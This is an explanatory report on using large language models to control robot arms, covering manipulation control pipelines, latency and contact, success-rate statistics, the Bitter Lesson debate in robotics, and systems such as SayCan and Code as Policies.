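# Large language models as the reasoning core of robots: the Bitter Lesson argument and its limits in physical manipulation

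## How robot arms are controlled and where a large model can fit

In robotic manipulation, machines grasp objects, move them, put them down and fit them together. For decades engineers programmed each motion by hand, and the robots worked mainly in fixed settings such as factory cells, where every part arrives in a known place. Large language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text, can also guide a robot's behavior because they contain general knowledge about cups, shelves and kitchens that no robot programmer wrote down. Researchers have let them make a growing share of a robot's decisions, encouraged in part by the Bitter Lesson, the argument that general methods that improve with computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. Roboticists use the term "policy" for the program or neural network that maps a robot's observations to its next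 actions, whether or not it includes a language model.

A robot arm is a chain of rigid links, usually with six or seven joints, each driven by a motor. At its end is a gripper or other hand, called the end effector. When the arm moves a cup from a table to a shelf, several steps of computation turn the camera image of the cup into motor torques. A large model can replace some of these steps.

### From camera image to motor command

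The robot first needs the cup's pose, meaning its position and orientation. A depth camera measures the distance from itself to each point in view, and software converts these measurements into coordinates fixed to the room. The conversion requires the camera's exact pose, and any error in that pose carries over into every later target.

Tedrake (2020), in *Robotic Manipulation*, the notes for an MIT course, works through the rest of the geometry with a foam brick. Applied to the cup, the method has an engineer choose a grasp pose for the gripper relative to the cup, plus a "pregrasp" pose a little above it, so that the last stretch of the approach is a straight line and the fingers do not knock the cup over. The gripper's target in the room is then a product of two poses:

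$$X_{\text{gripper}} = X_{\text{cup}} \cdot X_{\text{gripper relative to cup}}$$

If the cup is somewhere else, only the first factor changes. The job becomes a list of target poses (above the cup, at the cup, up again, in front of the shelf, on the shelf, back), with commands to close and open the fingers in between. At this stage Tedrake assumes a perfect measurement of the brick's pose, which no real robot has.

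A robot arm moves by turning motors at its joints, so a desired end-effector pose has to be converted into joint angles. This calculation is called inverse kinematics. A pose has six degrees of freedom, so an arm with seven joints can usually reach it in infinitely many ways, while a pose beyond the arm's reach has no solution. Tedrake solves the problem in small increments. A matrix called the Jacobian relates joint speeds to the gripper's velocity, and a generalized inverse of that matrix gives the smallest joint speeds that produce the desired velocity. When the arm is almost straight, this calculation can produce very large joint speeds for a modest gripper motion. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, found that off-the-shelf inverse kinematics failed frequently near such configurations on their six-joint arms, and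 worked with joint angles directly.

The target poses are seconds apart, and Tedrake's program interpolates between them. It moves the gripper in a straight line from one pose to the next and turns it smoothly between orientations. It times the longer moves at 10 cm per second, so a 30 cm reach takes three seconds.

At the bottom runs the motor controller. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, give a common form:

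$$u = K\,(q_{\text{des}} - q) + B\,(\dot q_{\text{des}} - \dot q) + f$$

Here *u* is the torque at the joints, *q* the measured joint angles and *q*<sub>des</sub> the desired ones; the dots denote speeds. *K* acts like a spring that pulls each joint toward its target, *B* acts like a damper, and *f* compensates for loads such as gravity and friction. According to Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview*, the company's arm, which is common in research, accepts commands and returns measurements 1,000 times a second, so the three-second reach takes 3,000 commands. A program that sends points less often can still drive such an arm if software fits smooth curves between them, as in *Real-time quintic Hermite interpolation for robot trajectory execution* (2020).

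Everything up to here is hand-engineered: people wrote the rules, the geometry and the physics, and the robot learned none of it from data.

### Speed, delay and contact

Sensing, deciding and moving form a control loop, whose rate is the number of cycles per second (Hz). Latency is the time between taking an observation and having the action computed from it. A high rate does not guarantee low latency, since a robot may execute commands at a high rate that were all computed from one old image.

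Suppose someone nudges the cup while the gripper is moving toward it. Under open-loop control, the robot carries out its planned motion anyway and misses, while under closed-loop control it looks again and corrects. Many real systems combine the two. The motor controller checks the joint angles 1,000 times a second, but the cup's position may come from a picture several seconds old.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculated in *FASTER* how long a robot takes to respond to a nudge if it alternates between computing and moving. With latency *L* and a motion of duration *E*, it responds after between *L* and 2*L* + *E*, depending on when the nudge comes, and after 1.5*L* + 0.5*E* on average. A small policy that computes for 0.1 seconds and then moves for 0.5 seconds therefore responds after 0.4 seconds on average. A large model that computes for 10 seconds and then moves for 2 seconds responds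 after 16 seconds on average. Software can hide part of the wait by computing the next motion during the current one.

Whether 16 seconds matters depends on the task. In a quasi-static task, nothing important changes while the robot waits. For example, a cup on a table stays where it is. Tasks where something important does change are called dynamic, and Lu and colleagues used one of these, table tennis, as a test. "Quasi-static" comes from mechanics, where it has a narrower meaning. *Planar Pushing*, from Introduction to Manipulation Notes, uses it for motion so slow that acceleration is negligible, which means an object stops moving as soon as the robot stops pushing it.

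Contact is a separate difficulty. A 5 mm error in the gripper's position does no harm on the way to the shelf, but at the shelf it may put the target 5 mm below the surface of the board. The cup stops at the board while the motor controller keeps pushing toward the target. The force can then build up until the motors reach their limit or something breaks, and the risk grows with the stiffness of the surroundings and the accuracy of the position control (Villani and De Schutter, *Force Control*, 2007). Under a simple controller the gripper behaves like a spring, so the force can be estimated as stiffness times displacement. At a stiffness of 2 newtons per millimeter, the 5 mm error presses the cup onto the board with 10 newtons, about the weight of a liter of water, and at 20 newtons per millimeter the force rises to 100 newtons.

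The usual remedy is compliance, or letting the arm give way. A springy wrist gives way at once, but it handles only small deviations and suits only the task it was made for. Software that reads a force sensor is more adaptable but slower, because it corrects an error only after it has occurred. Without compliance, fitting two parts together by position alone requires an accuracy about ten times finer than the parts' mechanical tolerance, according to Villani and De Schutter's rule. Cameras help only to a limited extent, because an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass, friction and contact state uncertain.

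A task is contact-rich if its success depends on forces between touching objects. The standard example is inserting a peg into a hole, which Introduction to Manipulation Notes also classes as quasi-static. A slow model may therefore have enough time to aim the peg but still be far too slow to correct the forces once the peg touches the rim.

### Learning from demonstrations

An engineer can program a robot arm to handle a cup by listing poses, but threading a cable tie is hard to program this way. Imitation learning replaces the program with a neural network that copies people. Zhao and colleagues built a pair of cheap arms that a person teleoperates, or steers remotely, by moving two smaller arms. The system records camera images and joint angles 50 times a second, and the network learns to predict from them what the person would do next. After training on about 50 demonstrations, totaling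 roughly ten minutes, the network succeeded 80 to 90 percent of the time on tasks such as slotting a battery into place. The arms are accurate only to 5–8 mm, but constant visual feedback compensated for the error.

Policies of this kind tend to drift. Each small error moves the robot slightly further from the situations in the demonstrations, which is likely to make the next prediction worse. Zhao and colleagues countered this with action chunks, short sequences of future actions that the network produces in one run. With chunks of 100 actions, an eight-second motion at 50 Hz takes four predictions instead of 400. However, the robot runs open-loop within each chunk unless it keeps computing overlapping chunks and averages them, as theirs did.

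### Four positions for a large model

A policy trained on 50 demonstrations of one task cannot interpret "put the clean cup with the others". Large models can, and vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can also relate the sentence to what the camera shows. This report uses "frontier models" to mean the most capable general-purpose models of their time, excluding any trained specifically to control robots. They need a harness to act, which is software that supplies a model's observations and tools and carries out its commands. *Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) sorts harnesses by whether the robot's actions come from ready-made tools and code, a separate learned policy, or the frontier model itself. A large model could do four jobs in the cup task.

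A large model can choose among skills. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, drew up 551 short skills for a mobile kitchen robot, such as picking up a particular can, and had a language model choose among a subset of them. Their system, SayCan, multiplies two probabilities for each skill. The language model estimates how plausible the skill is as the next step, and a separately trained network estimates how likely it is to succeed from the robot's present situation. Suppose "pick up the cup" gets 0.6 from the language model but only 0.1 from the other network, because no cup is in view, while "go to the table" gets 0.3 and 0.9. The products are 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot drives to the table first. The robot learned the skills from data, but people decided which skills should exist and wrote their descriptions, and the model cannot select a motion that is missing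 from the list.

The model can also write control code. Code as Policies, as Gao and colleagues describe it, composes existing perception and control functions into new programs. A program for the cup could find a free spot on the shelf, calculate a pose above it and retry the grasp if the gripper comes up empty. Loops, conditions and arithmetic make this much more flexible than a list of skills. The functions these programs call, such as object detection, grasp detection and motion planning, are still either hand-engineered or specialized networks.

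Another approach is to retrain the model itself. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is pretrained on images and text, then trained on robot data until it outputs actions. World action models (WAMs) jointly predict how the scene will change and which actions to take. Neither needs the menu or the library of functions, but both need robot data. Gao and colleagues put the data for further training of π0, a VLA, at roughly 5 to over 100 hours, depending on the task. People still define what each output number means, including its units, timing and coordinate frame. The same numbers in a rotated frame send the gripper in a different direction. A conventional motor controller often runs below the model.

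In direct control, the frontier model issues the movement commands itself, usually as target poses, so nobody has to write or train a skill for a particular object such as a cup. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, two camera views and asked it where the gripper should go next. The real-world attempts were zero-shot, meaning the model had no training or worked examples for the task. Engineers still design the inverse kinematics, interpolation and motor controller by hand. They also design the harness, choosing the camera views, the image resolution and the number of time steps for each command.

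All four arrangements leave the fast motor controller in place. A large model can also influence a robot without running on it. In distillation, a smaller or faster model trains on a larger model's output, which here includes demonstrations the larger model performs.

### How far to trust a success rate

Researchers compare these designs mainly by success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task. The rate depends on decisions that the percentage doesn't show, such as whether to count a cup that ends up on its side, a second try, or a try with help from the operator. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) recommends that researchers write down the criteria before the run, have someone else do the scoring, and report counts instead of percentages.

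The counts are often small, since physical trials are slow and somebody has to put the cup back each time. Wu and colleagues' system succeeded in 15 of 20 real-world attempts, or 75 percent. The Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses for robot trials, gives the range of true success rates that fit such a result at the 95 percent level. For an observed rate *p̂* in *n* independent trials, with *z* = 1.96, its two ends are

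$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}} = \frac{0.846 \pm 0.213}{1.192}$$

for *p̂* = 0.75 and *n* = 20, or 53 to 89 percent. The system may be little better than a coin toss at these tasks, or it may succeed almost nine times in ten.

Those 20 attempts were split evenly among four tasks, and the range for a single task is even wider. The robot succeeded at arranging flowers in three of five attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 23 to 88 percent. It stacked blocks in all five attempts, but the true rate could still be as low as 57 percent. Simulated trials are easier to run, and Wu and colleagues compared versions of their harness using 60 runs each. One version succeeded in 50 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of 72 to 91 percent. The next succeeded in 54, but chance alone could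 explain the gain.

Comparing robot policies reliably takes more trials than most people expect. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeds in 15 of 18 attempts (83 percent) and another in 11 of 17 (65 percent). Even with 20 trials per policy, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, an 18-point gap leaves more than a one-in-ten chance that the policy with the lower score is the better one. Gao and colleagues calculate that distinguishing a true success rate of 60 percent from one of 70 percent takes about 356 trials per policy. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark on which many of the newer systems have results, runs each task ten times. It reports an uncertainty of about 30 points either way for a single task when the success rate is near 50 percent, and recommends at least 100 runs for any claim about one task. The average over all tasks is much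 less uncertain.

More runs of the same task do not help with every question, though. Support for a claim that a robot can handle cups it has never seen depends on how many different cups it was tested on.

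## The Bitter Lesson and the objections to it in robotics

The case for giving large models more of a robot's decisions rests largely on *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay about other fields of AI. The essay draws on seventy years of research to argue that general methods that exploit computing power end up well ahead of methods built on human knowledge. Rich Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, and later shared a Turing Award. His essay does not mention robots, and roboticists still disagree about how much of its argument applies to robots.

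### What Sutton argued

The argument starts from the falling cost of computation. Computing power is roughly constant during a single research project, so a team that wants better results soon will add what people already know about the problem. A few years later, the same money buys far more computation, and methods that can use the extra computation overtake the others. Sutton names two kinds of method that keep improving with more computation, which are learning and search, in which a computer examines a very large number of possibilities.

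The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while most researchers had tried to capture how good players understand the game. About twenty years later, programs beat champion Go players by combining search with learning from games they played against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract in a competition in the 1970s, and neural networks later relied even less on such knowledge. Vision researchers once wrote programs that looked for edges and simple solid shapes, but later replaced them with neural networks.

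Sutton sees one pattern in all four fields. Researchers build their knowledge into a system, which always helps in the short term and satisfies them. Progress then levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even hold it back. Eventually a breakthrough comes from the opposing approach, which applies more computation to search and learning. The lesson is bitter because the researchers had hoped their own approach would succeed.

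Sutton gives no date by which this must happen, and his evidence from four fields does not prove anything about robotics. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, a 2025 comment on the essay, DeLong accepts the lesson for problems that resemble search and learning and asks where that set of problems ends. A Go program can play itself as fast as the hardware allows, so more computation gives it more experience, but a robot arm practicing with a real cup gets one hour of experience per hour. Sutton also did not name language models as the general method that would win. DeLong's reading list includes a 2025 interview with Sutton entitled "Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end".

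People use the phrase "Bitter Lesson" for two claims. The weak reading is that methods which scale with computation win in the long run. The strong reading is that built-in knowledge is useless. Sutton's text supports the weak reading and contradicts the strong one, since he grants that built-in knowledge helps at first and that using it and scaling computation "need not run counter to each other". His advice, though, comes close to the strong reading, because he wants researchers to stop building in simple ideas of space and objects, and the pose of a cup is such an idea. An engineer who has to deliver a working robot next year can accept the weak reading and keep using inverse kinematics. The weak reading matters more to someone planning ten years of research.

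### The record of the hand-engineered pipeline

A conventional program for picking things up has four stages. Object detection finds the cup in the image. Pose estimation may fit a stored 3D model of the cup to the points from a depth camera. Grasp planning compares possible finger placements and chooses one that should hold. Motion planning searches for a path that keeps the arm clear of the shelf and the table. Search is one of the two methods Sutton favors, so even this pipeline does not rely on human knowledge alone. The human knowledge is mostly in the object models, the grasp rules and the division into stages.

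Dividing the work into four stages makes faults easy to find, because an engineer can test each stage separately, but it also lets errors accumulate. If each stage works 95 percent of the time and failures are independent, all four work in about 81 percent of attempts (0.95⁴). A stage can fail because a transparent cup gives the depth camera few usable points, or because a crumpled bag matches no stored model.

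Amazon held a public competition in which robots had to take items from a warehouse shelf without human help. Correll, Bekris and colleagues (2016) surveyed 26 participating teams in *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge*. They judged perception, grasping and motion planning mature enough to explore automating simple warehouse tasks in "semi-structured environments", which is a modest conclusion after decades of work on all three.

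The next year's results were better. According to *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016), the winning robot picked 9 of 12 items, taking 30 seconds for the first, and the ten best teams raised their average picking score by 38 percent although the bins were more cluttered. The winner still missed a quarter of the items, and with so few items, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47 to 91 percent. The other leading teams had their robots place a board below the shelf as a ramp, so that dropped items slid into the container. This improved their scores, as Sutton would expect of built-in knowledge in the short term, but a ramp made for one shelf would not help a robot in a kitchen. The winning system already used deep learning alongside grasp and motion planning, so it was not purely hand-engineered.

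Although the approach's scores rose by 38 percent in a year, it did not spread from shelves and factory cells to places where nobody has modeled the objects, which is better evidence that it had stalled. Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, made this point in a 2025 debate on whether data will solve robotics. In MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, she said that physics provides clean models for controlled environments, but that outside them "those assumptions collapse". Russ Tedrake, who argued the same side, described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of varying size and firmness. As his team added demonstrations across several tasks, the robot began to recover from errors in ways that engineers previously had to program.

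The hand-engineered approach is still very successful in fixed settings. More than four million industrial arms were working in factories in 2023, most of them doing highly repetitive jobs such as welding and spot-painting. Their hands are simple. The most common type has two parallel fingers that open and close and dates from the 1960s, while suction cups handle many packages. Leslie Kaelbling, who defended mathematical models in the debate, also argued for keeping them where safety is at stake, because a system without a model may work until it suddenly fails, and nobody can say why.

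### Two versions for robots

Karol Hausman, then a roboticist at Google, proposed a "Bitter Lesson 2.0" in January 2023. Sutton had advised researchers to work on methods that benefit from a trend outside their field, which was cheaper computation. Hausman applied the same reasoning to data, which he considered the main bottleneck in robotics. He assumed that robots alone could not generate enough of it, so he looked to another outside trend, foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many uses. He regarded these large models as a condensed form of the internet's data, and predicted that methods that use them would outperform others.

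Hausman's claim is bolder than Sutton's because it predicts that knowledge gained from text and pictures will carry over to the task of moving objects. Sutton drew on decades of falling computing prices that had already happened.

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, disputes the assumption that robots cannot collect enough data. His essay *Sporks of AGI* is about the surrogate data that researchers use in place of data from real robots, such as simulations, videos of people and recordings made with hand-held grippers. In the comments, readers reconstruct his argument roughly as follows. People have to design how the surrogate corresponds to the robot, which builds in human knowledge of the kind Sutton warned about. A stronger model also gets better at telling surrogate data from real data, so less of what it learns carries over. Hiding the differences from the model only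 makes it weaker. Surrogate data can therefore supplement real data but not replace it. One reader objected that tennis players acquire most of their skill in drills, which are a surrogate for matches.

Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, co-authored by Levine, trained VLAs on videos of people doing things that the robot data did not cover. The videos helped only once the model had first trained on a large and varied enough set of robot data. This supports the view that real data has to come first. It fits less well with the idea that stronger models gain less from surrogates for real robot data, because here the models with more training gained more from the videos.

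Levine also thinks that researchers exaggerate how hard it is to collect real-world data. In *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (Heater, 2026), he says that it is no harder than building a house or a bridge, but that researchers don't enjoy the work. His evidence for general models comes from an earlier project, in which 33 other laboratories donated data from their own robots. His team trained one model on all the data and sent it to some of the laboratories, which compared it with their own systems. The general model's success rate was 50 percent higher on average. The tasks were simple academic ones, and the laboratories' own systems may also have been learned, so the result is not a clear test of learning against engineering. It does suggest that a general model can beat specialized ones in the laboratories that built them.

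### Human design in another place

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot, answered Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He thinks the successful systems still contain human knowledge. Vision networks, for example, use convolution, which applies the same small filter everywhere in an image so that the network recognizes a cup wherever it appears. People built convolution into the networks because learning it from scratch would take orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the rest of the network's structure, assemble the training data and write the labels. Brooks calls it "sleight of hand" to count this as learning without human help.

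He is right about the facts, and Sutton's essay itself names convolution as something modern networks keep. The remaining dispute is over how widely each piece of human work applies. A rule for gripping a cup by its handle is useful only for cups with handles, whereas convolution is useful for every object in every photograph. A commenter on Brooks's blog suggested the sensible criterion of building in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. By that standard, inverse kinematics is good to build in, since an arm's geometry is the same in every task, and a fixed menu of skills is worse. The same criterion applies to the harness around a frontier model. If engineers have to rewrite the harness for every task, they are doing as much hand-engineering as before in a different part of the system.

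Brooks also objected to the cost. He wrote that chips were improving much more slowly than before, and that a self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. The slowdown has not stopped the growth of large models so far. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training took 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5.0 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4 in 2025, about 1,600 times as many. However, much of that growth came from spending more money, so Brooks's demand that researchers count the total cost of a solution still applies. A small robot still cannot carry the hardware for the largest models and has to reach them over a network.

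### Missing touch data

Brooks returned to the subject in 2025 in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He grants that learning from large datasets transformed speech recognition, image labeling and language, but argues that in each case it worked on signals that people had already learned to capture well. Speech systems typically cut sound into frames of around 25 milliseconds and split them into frequency bands, using techniques developed for telephone networks. Language models receive text, which people invented to carry language across time and distance, divided into word fragments from a vocabulary of some 50,000. Touch has no such tradition, and there is no standard way to record, send or replay it.

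People rely heavily on touch to handle objects. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are anesthetized, and she fumbles, fails to pick up a dropped match and takes about four times as long. Brooks concludes that companies training humanoid robots on video alone are collecting the wrong data. He expects profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

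The films are weaker evidence than he suggests. The woman did eventually light the match, although she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand, which a robot with only cameras cannot do. Touch made her faster and more reliable, but slow, clumsy handling may be good enough for many household jobs.

Some direct evidence also counts against Brooks. He had pointed to a list of fifteen everyday tasks, compiled by his colleague Benjie Holson, as examples of what humanoids would need to master. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes attempts at tasks from that list. Levine told Heater that the company's existing model could do almost all the tasks it tried, including washing a frying pan and making a peanut butter sandwich, after training on a little specialized data. He described the model as taking in camera images and putting out up to 38 numbers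 for the robot's joints, and did not mention touch. He also acknowledged that a robot may make the sandwich well nine times in ten, but drop it on the floor the tenth time and have to clean up.

None of this settles the question for contact-rich tasks, where frontier models still fail often. The people who argue for data also partly agree with Brooks. Rus's group records fingertip pressure while volunteers chop vegetables and pour liquids, and Tedrake thinks success will require sensors for force and touch. The RAI Institute, a robotics laboratory, likewise says that force and tactile data are scarce compared with the images and audio available online. Brooks objects mainly to the data that companies collect now, and if researchers find a good way to record touch, learning from it would be entirely in the spirit of Sutton's essay.

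Brooks also objects that no one has yet made jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. This is a hardware problem, so more training data will not solve it.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, accepts the weak reading of the Bitter Lesson but asks how long "the long run" will be in robotics. In *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset he knew of held about one year of experience.

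The first number is easy to check. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, assumes a reading speed of 300 words a minute and 1.3 tokens per word, a token being one of the word fragments a language model processes. Someone who never stopped reading would get through

$$300 \times 1.3 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365.25 \approx 205 \text{ million tokens a year},$$

so 100,000 years of reading comes to about 20 trillion tokens. Reading for eight hours a day, it comes to about 7 trillion. Models do train on trillions of tokens, and the estimate is therefore the right order of magnitude. The second number holds up as well, at least for its time: Physical Intelligence collected about 10,000 hours for its first model, which is 1.1 years.

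It does not follow that general-purpose robots are 100,000 years away, and Goldberg says so only on the assumption that data collection continues at the current rate. The time needed is

$$T = \frac{D}{N \cdot u}$$

where *D* is the amount of data in years, *N* the number of robots and *u* the share of the day that each spends collecting. With *D* = 100,000 and eight-hour days, a thousand robots would take 300 years and ten thousand would take 30. A million robots, the number Levine asks people to imagine, would take under four months.

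*How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* also estimates that collecting the data would take less than a year, but with a much smaller fleet. The target is 2 trillion tokens, the amount used to train the language model Llama 2. One robot producing ten useful tokens a second would need about 6,300 years running continuously, which the post raises to 70,000 to allow for idle time and useless data. A thousand robots would cut this to 70 years. If each year of robot data is supplemented with ten years' worth of simulation, and human video multiplies the total by ten again, the project would take 0.7 years and cost perhaps a billion dollars.

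The rate of ten tokens a second is a guess, and the two factors of ten multiply only if robots learn different things from simulation and video. Goldberg doubts that either source will help much with manipulation. Simulation works well for robots that walk or do backflips, but its small errors in friction and contact are enough to make a robot drop a glass. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but computer vision cannot yet recover precise finger motions from it. Robot data also needs variety. Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages, but a robot cannot learn to load a dishwasher from that data.

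Goldberg proposes what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering", which combines hand-built modules with learning to make a robot reliable enough to sell for one job. The robot collects data as it works, and that data is used to improve it and prepare it for similar jobs. Goldberg gives Waymo's robotaxis and Ambi's sorting machines as examples. Ambi's machines still drop a package a few times an hour, and then a person helps. Levine proposes much the same cycle but wants to start it with a general learned model. Goldberg and Levine both have companies that depend on their being right, as does Brooks, who builds wheeled robots for warehouses.

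Hausman's version of the lesson offers a different way around the gap, because a robot that uses a frontier model already benefits from those 100,000 years of reading and lacks only what text and images cannot teach. Experiments are needed to determine how much that is for a task such as putting a cup on a shelf. The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) quotes Goldberg as expecting robots to need more data than language models did, because physical work is more complex. Frontier models have begun to move robots without any robot training, which suggests that his expectation is too pessimistic for at least some tasks.

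### One percent of the computation

Learned robot models are also trained with little computation by the standards of AI. Epoch AI collected 26 manipulation models that researchers had tested on real robots and for which it could estimate the training computation. It fitted trend lines to the largest of these models and to the largest AI models of any kind. By these trends, the leading manipulation models in August 2025 used about 1 percent as much training computation as the leading AI models. The sample leaves out some important systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, because Epoch AI could not estimate their training computation to within a factor of about 30.

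Most of even that 1 percent is not robot training, because Epoch AI counts all the computation that went into any part of a model that affects the robot's actions, including earlier training on text and images. Epoch AI could isolate the robot-specific training in ten cases, and the largest used about 10²³ operations, roughly 1/5,000 of Grok 4's total.

The same companies often build both kinds of model, so Epoch AI doubts that they lack access to computation. It thinks they cannot yet use more of it effectively, mainly because they have too little robot data and perhaps also because of hardware limits. If so, nobody had really tested Sutton's argument on robots by 2025. The failures of robot models that year are poor evidence against methods that scale, because those models had not been scaled. They don't support such methods either, since more computation may do little without more data.

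SayCan, a 2022 kitchen robot whose language model chose among ready-made skills, is the one system in the sample far above the trend for its time. Epoch AI counts all of PaLM's training computation toward the robot because SayCan used PaLM, one of the largest language models of the day, without retraining it. By that accounting, any robot controlled by a current frontier model has all of that model's training computation behind it, and the gap between robots and frontier models disappears. This method doesn't measure whether the computation helps a robot handle objects.

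### Three predictions

"In the long run" is too vague to test, but three more specific predictions follow if the lesson applies to robots in Hausman's form.

If the Bitter Lesson argument holds for manipulation, models that are better at general reasoning and vision should also be better at manipulation when researchers change only the frontier model and keep the robot, tasks and harness the same. Similar success rates across models would suggest that the bottleneck is the data, the sensors or the robot's hand. The comparison could mislead if engineers tuned the harness to one model, or if a newer model saw the benchmark in training. Detecting modest differences would also take hundreds of trials per model.

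**Hand-built parts stop helping.** Researchers can remove a grasp planner or a skill library and measure how much the success rate drops with a weak model and with a strong one. The drop should shrink as models improve. If Sutton is right that built-in knowledge holds progress back, removing the part should eventually raise the success rate. Goldberg would expect the drop to remain large for years in work that has to be reliable. Parts that encode facts about the robot's arm, such as inverse kinematics, may stay useful indefinitely without contradicting the weak reading of the Bitter Lesson.

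If the Bitter Lesson holds for robotics, the number of demonstrations a system needs to reach a given success rate on a new task should fall as the underlying general model gets stronger, toward zero for some tasks. Levine's position implies that real robot data will remain essential whatever else a model has learned. Brooks's position implies that the effect will depend on the task, and that the number will fall little for tasks people do by feel until somebody records what the fingers sense.

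## Language models that direct hand-built robot skills

A language model can direct a robot without working out any movement itself if people give it skills or functions to call. Researchers can remove these skills and functions, or keep them and change the model, which makes such robots useful for testing the Bitter Lesson argument. Newer experiments give less support to the suspicion, reasonable in 2022, that the skills and functions limit the robot more than the model does.

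### Choosing from a list of skills

SayCan, the 2022 kitchen robot, multiplies the probability that a skill is the right next step by the probability that the skill will succeed, and picks the skill with the highest product. A language model estimates the first probability by scoring each skill's description as the next entry in a dialogue where a user makes a request and the robot lists its steps. The second probability comes from a value function, a network trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Ahn and colleagues justify multiplying the two by assuming that a skill that fails makes no progress.

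Suppose a user has spilled a drink and asks for help, and no sponge is in view. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

| Skill | Language model | Value function | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Pick up the drink can | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.080 |

The robot looks for a sponge. SayCan adds that step to the dialogue and scores every skill again, repeating the process until "done" scores highest. The method depends on both numbers being roughly right. If the value function mistook a yellow packet for a sponge and gave the first skill 0.60, that skill's product would rise to 0.30 and the robot would reach for the packet.

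Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions and had three people judge each plan and execution. In a mock kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills 84 percent of the time and carried it out 74 percent of the time. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81 and 60 percent, so planning and execution each accounted for about half of the failures. Without the value function, planning success in the mock kitchen dropped to 67 percent. On the longest tasks, the language model often stopped too early, for example after bringing one of two objects.

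### Writing a program

A request to move a can "a bit to the right" defeats a list of skills unless somebody has prepared a skill for exactly that. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, had the language model write a short Python program instead. The prompt contains the names of the available functions and some example commands with matching code. For a new command, the model might produce something like this:

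```python
# put the cup 10 cm to the left of the bowl
target = get_pos("bowl") + [-0.10, 0]
put_first_on_second("cup", target)
if distance(get_pos("cup"), target) > 0.03:
    put_first_on_second("cup", target)
```

The function `get_pos` runs an object detector and returns a position on the table in meters. `put_first_on_second` contains the whole pick-and-place motion. The last two lines check the cup's position again and retry once if it is more than 3 cm from its target. If `distance` does not exist yet, the system prompts the model to write that function too. Breaking problems up in this way raised the largest model's score on 37 robot programming exercises from 81 to 95 percent.

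Suppose `get_pos` places the bowl 6 cm too far to the right. The subtraction is correct, but the target is only 4 cm from the bowl's true center, and the cup lands on the bowl. Python raises no error, and the final check passes because it compares the cup with the same wrong target. If the error is in the cup's position instead, the gripper misses the cup, and the retry may repeat the mistake.

*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case like this in simulation. A grasp function returned a point near the robot's base, about 65 cm from where another function had located the cube. The model's first program used the point without checking it. The model then detected the mismatch from the printed positions and added a rule to its next program. If a grasp point is within 20 cm of the base, the program uses the cube's own position and grips from above. This rule corrects the original error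 but would miss a wrong point 30 cm from the base. When several models drafted programs for the same task and another model call merged them, the first merged program tended to include such fallbacks already.

In simulated tests with 50 trials per task, Liang and colleagues' system succeeded in 80 percent of multi-step tasks with unfamiliar instructions and objects, and in 62 percent of new tasks that needed spatial reasoning. CLIPort, a policy trained on 30,000 demonstrations, scored about zero on both. But CLIPort scored higher on spatial tasks that resembled its training data, at 97 percent compared with 89 percent for Liang and colleagues' system. Liang and colleagues named the available functions as a main limitation. A program cannot act on something that no perception function can describe, such as whether a path is "bumpy", or use a motion that nobody has provided.

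### Removing the ready-made functions

A function like `put_first_on_second` contains much of the solution, so a high score may reflect the engineer's work more than the model's ability. To separate these two contributions, Fu and colleagues tested 12 models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on seven simulated tasks such as stacking cubes, inserting a peg and passing an object between two arms. They ran 100 trials of each task at each level of help.

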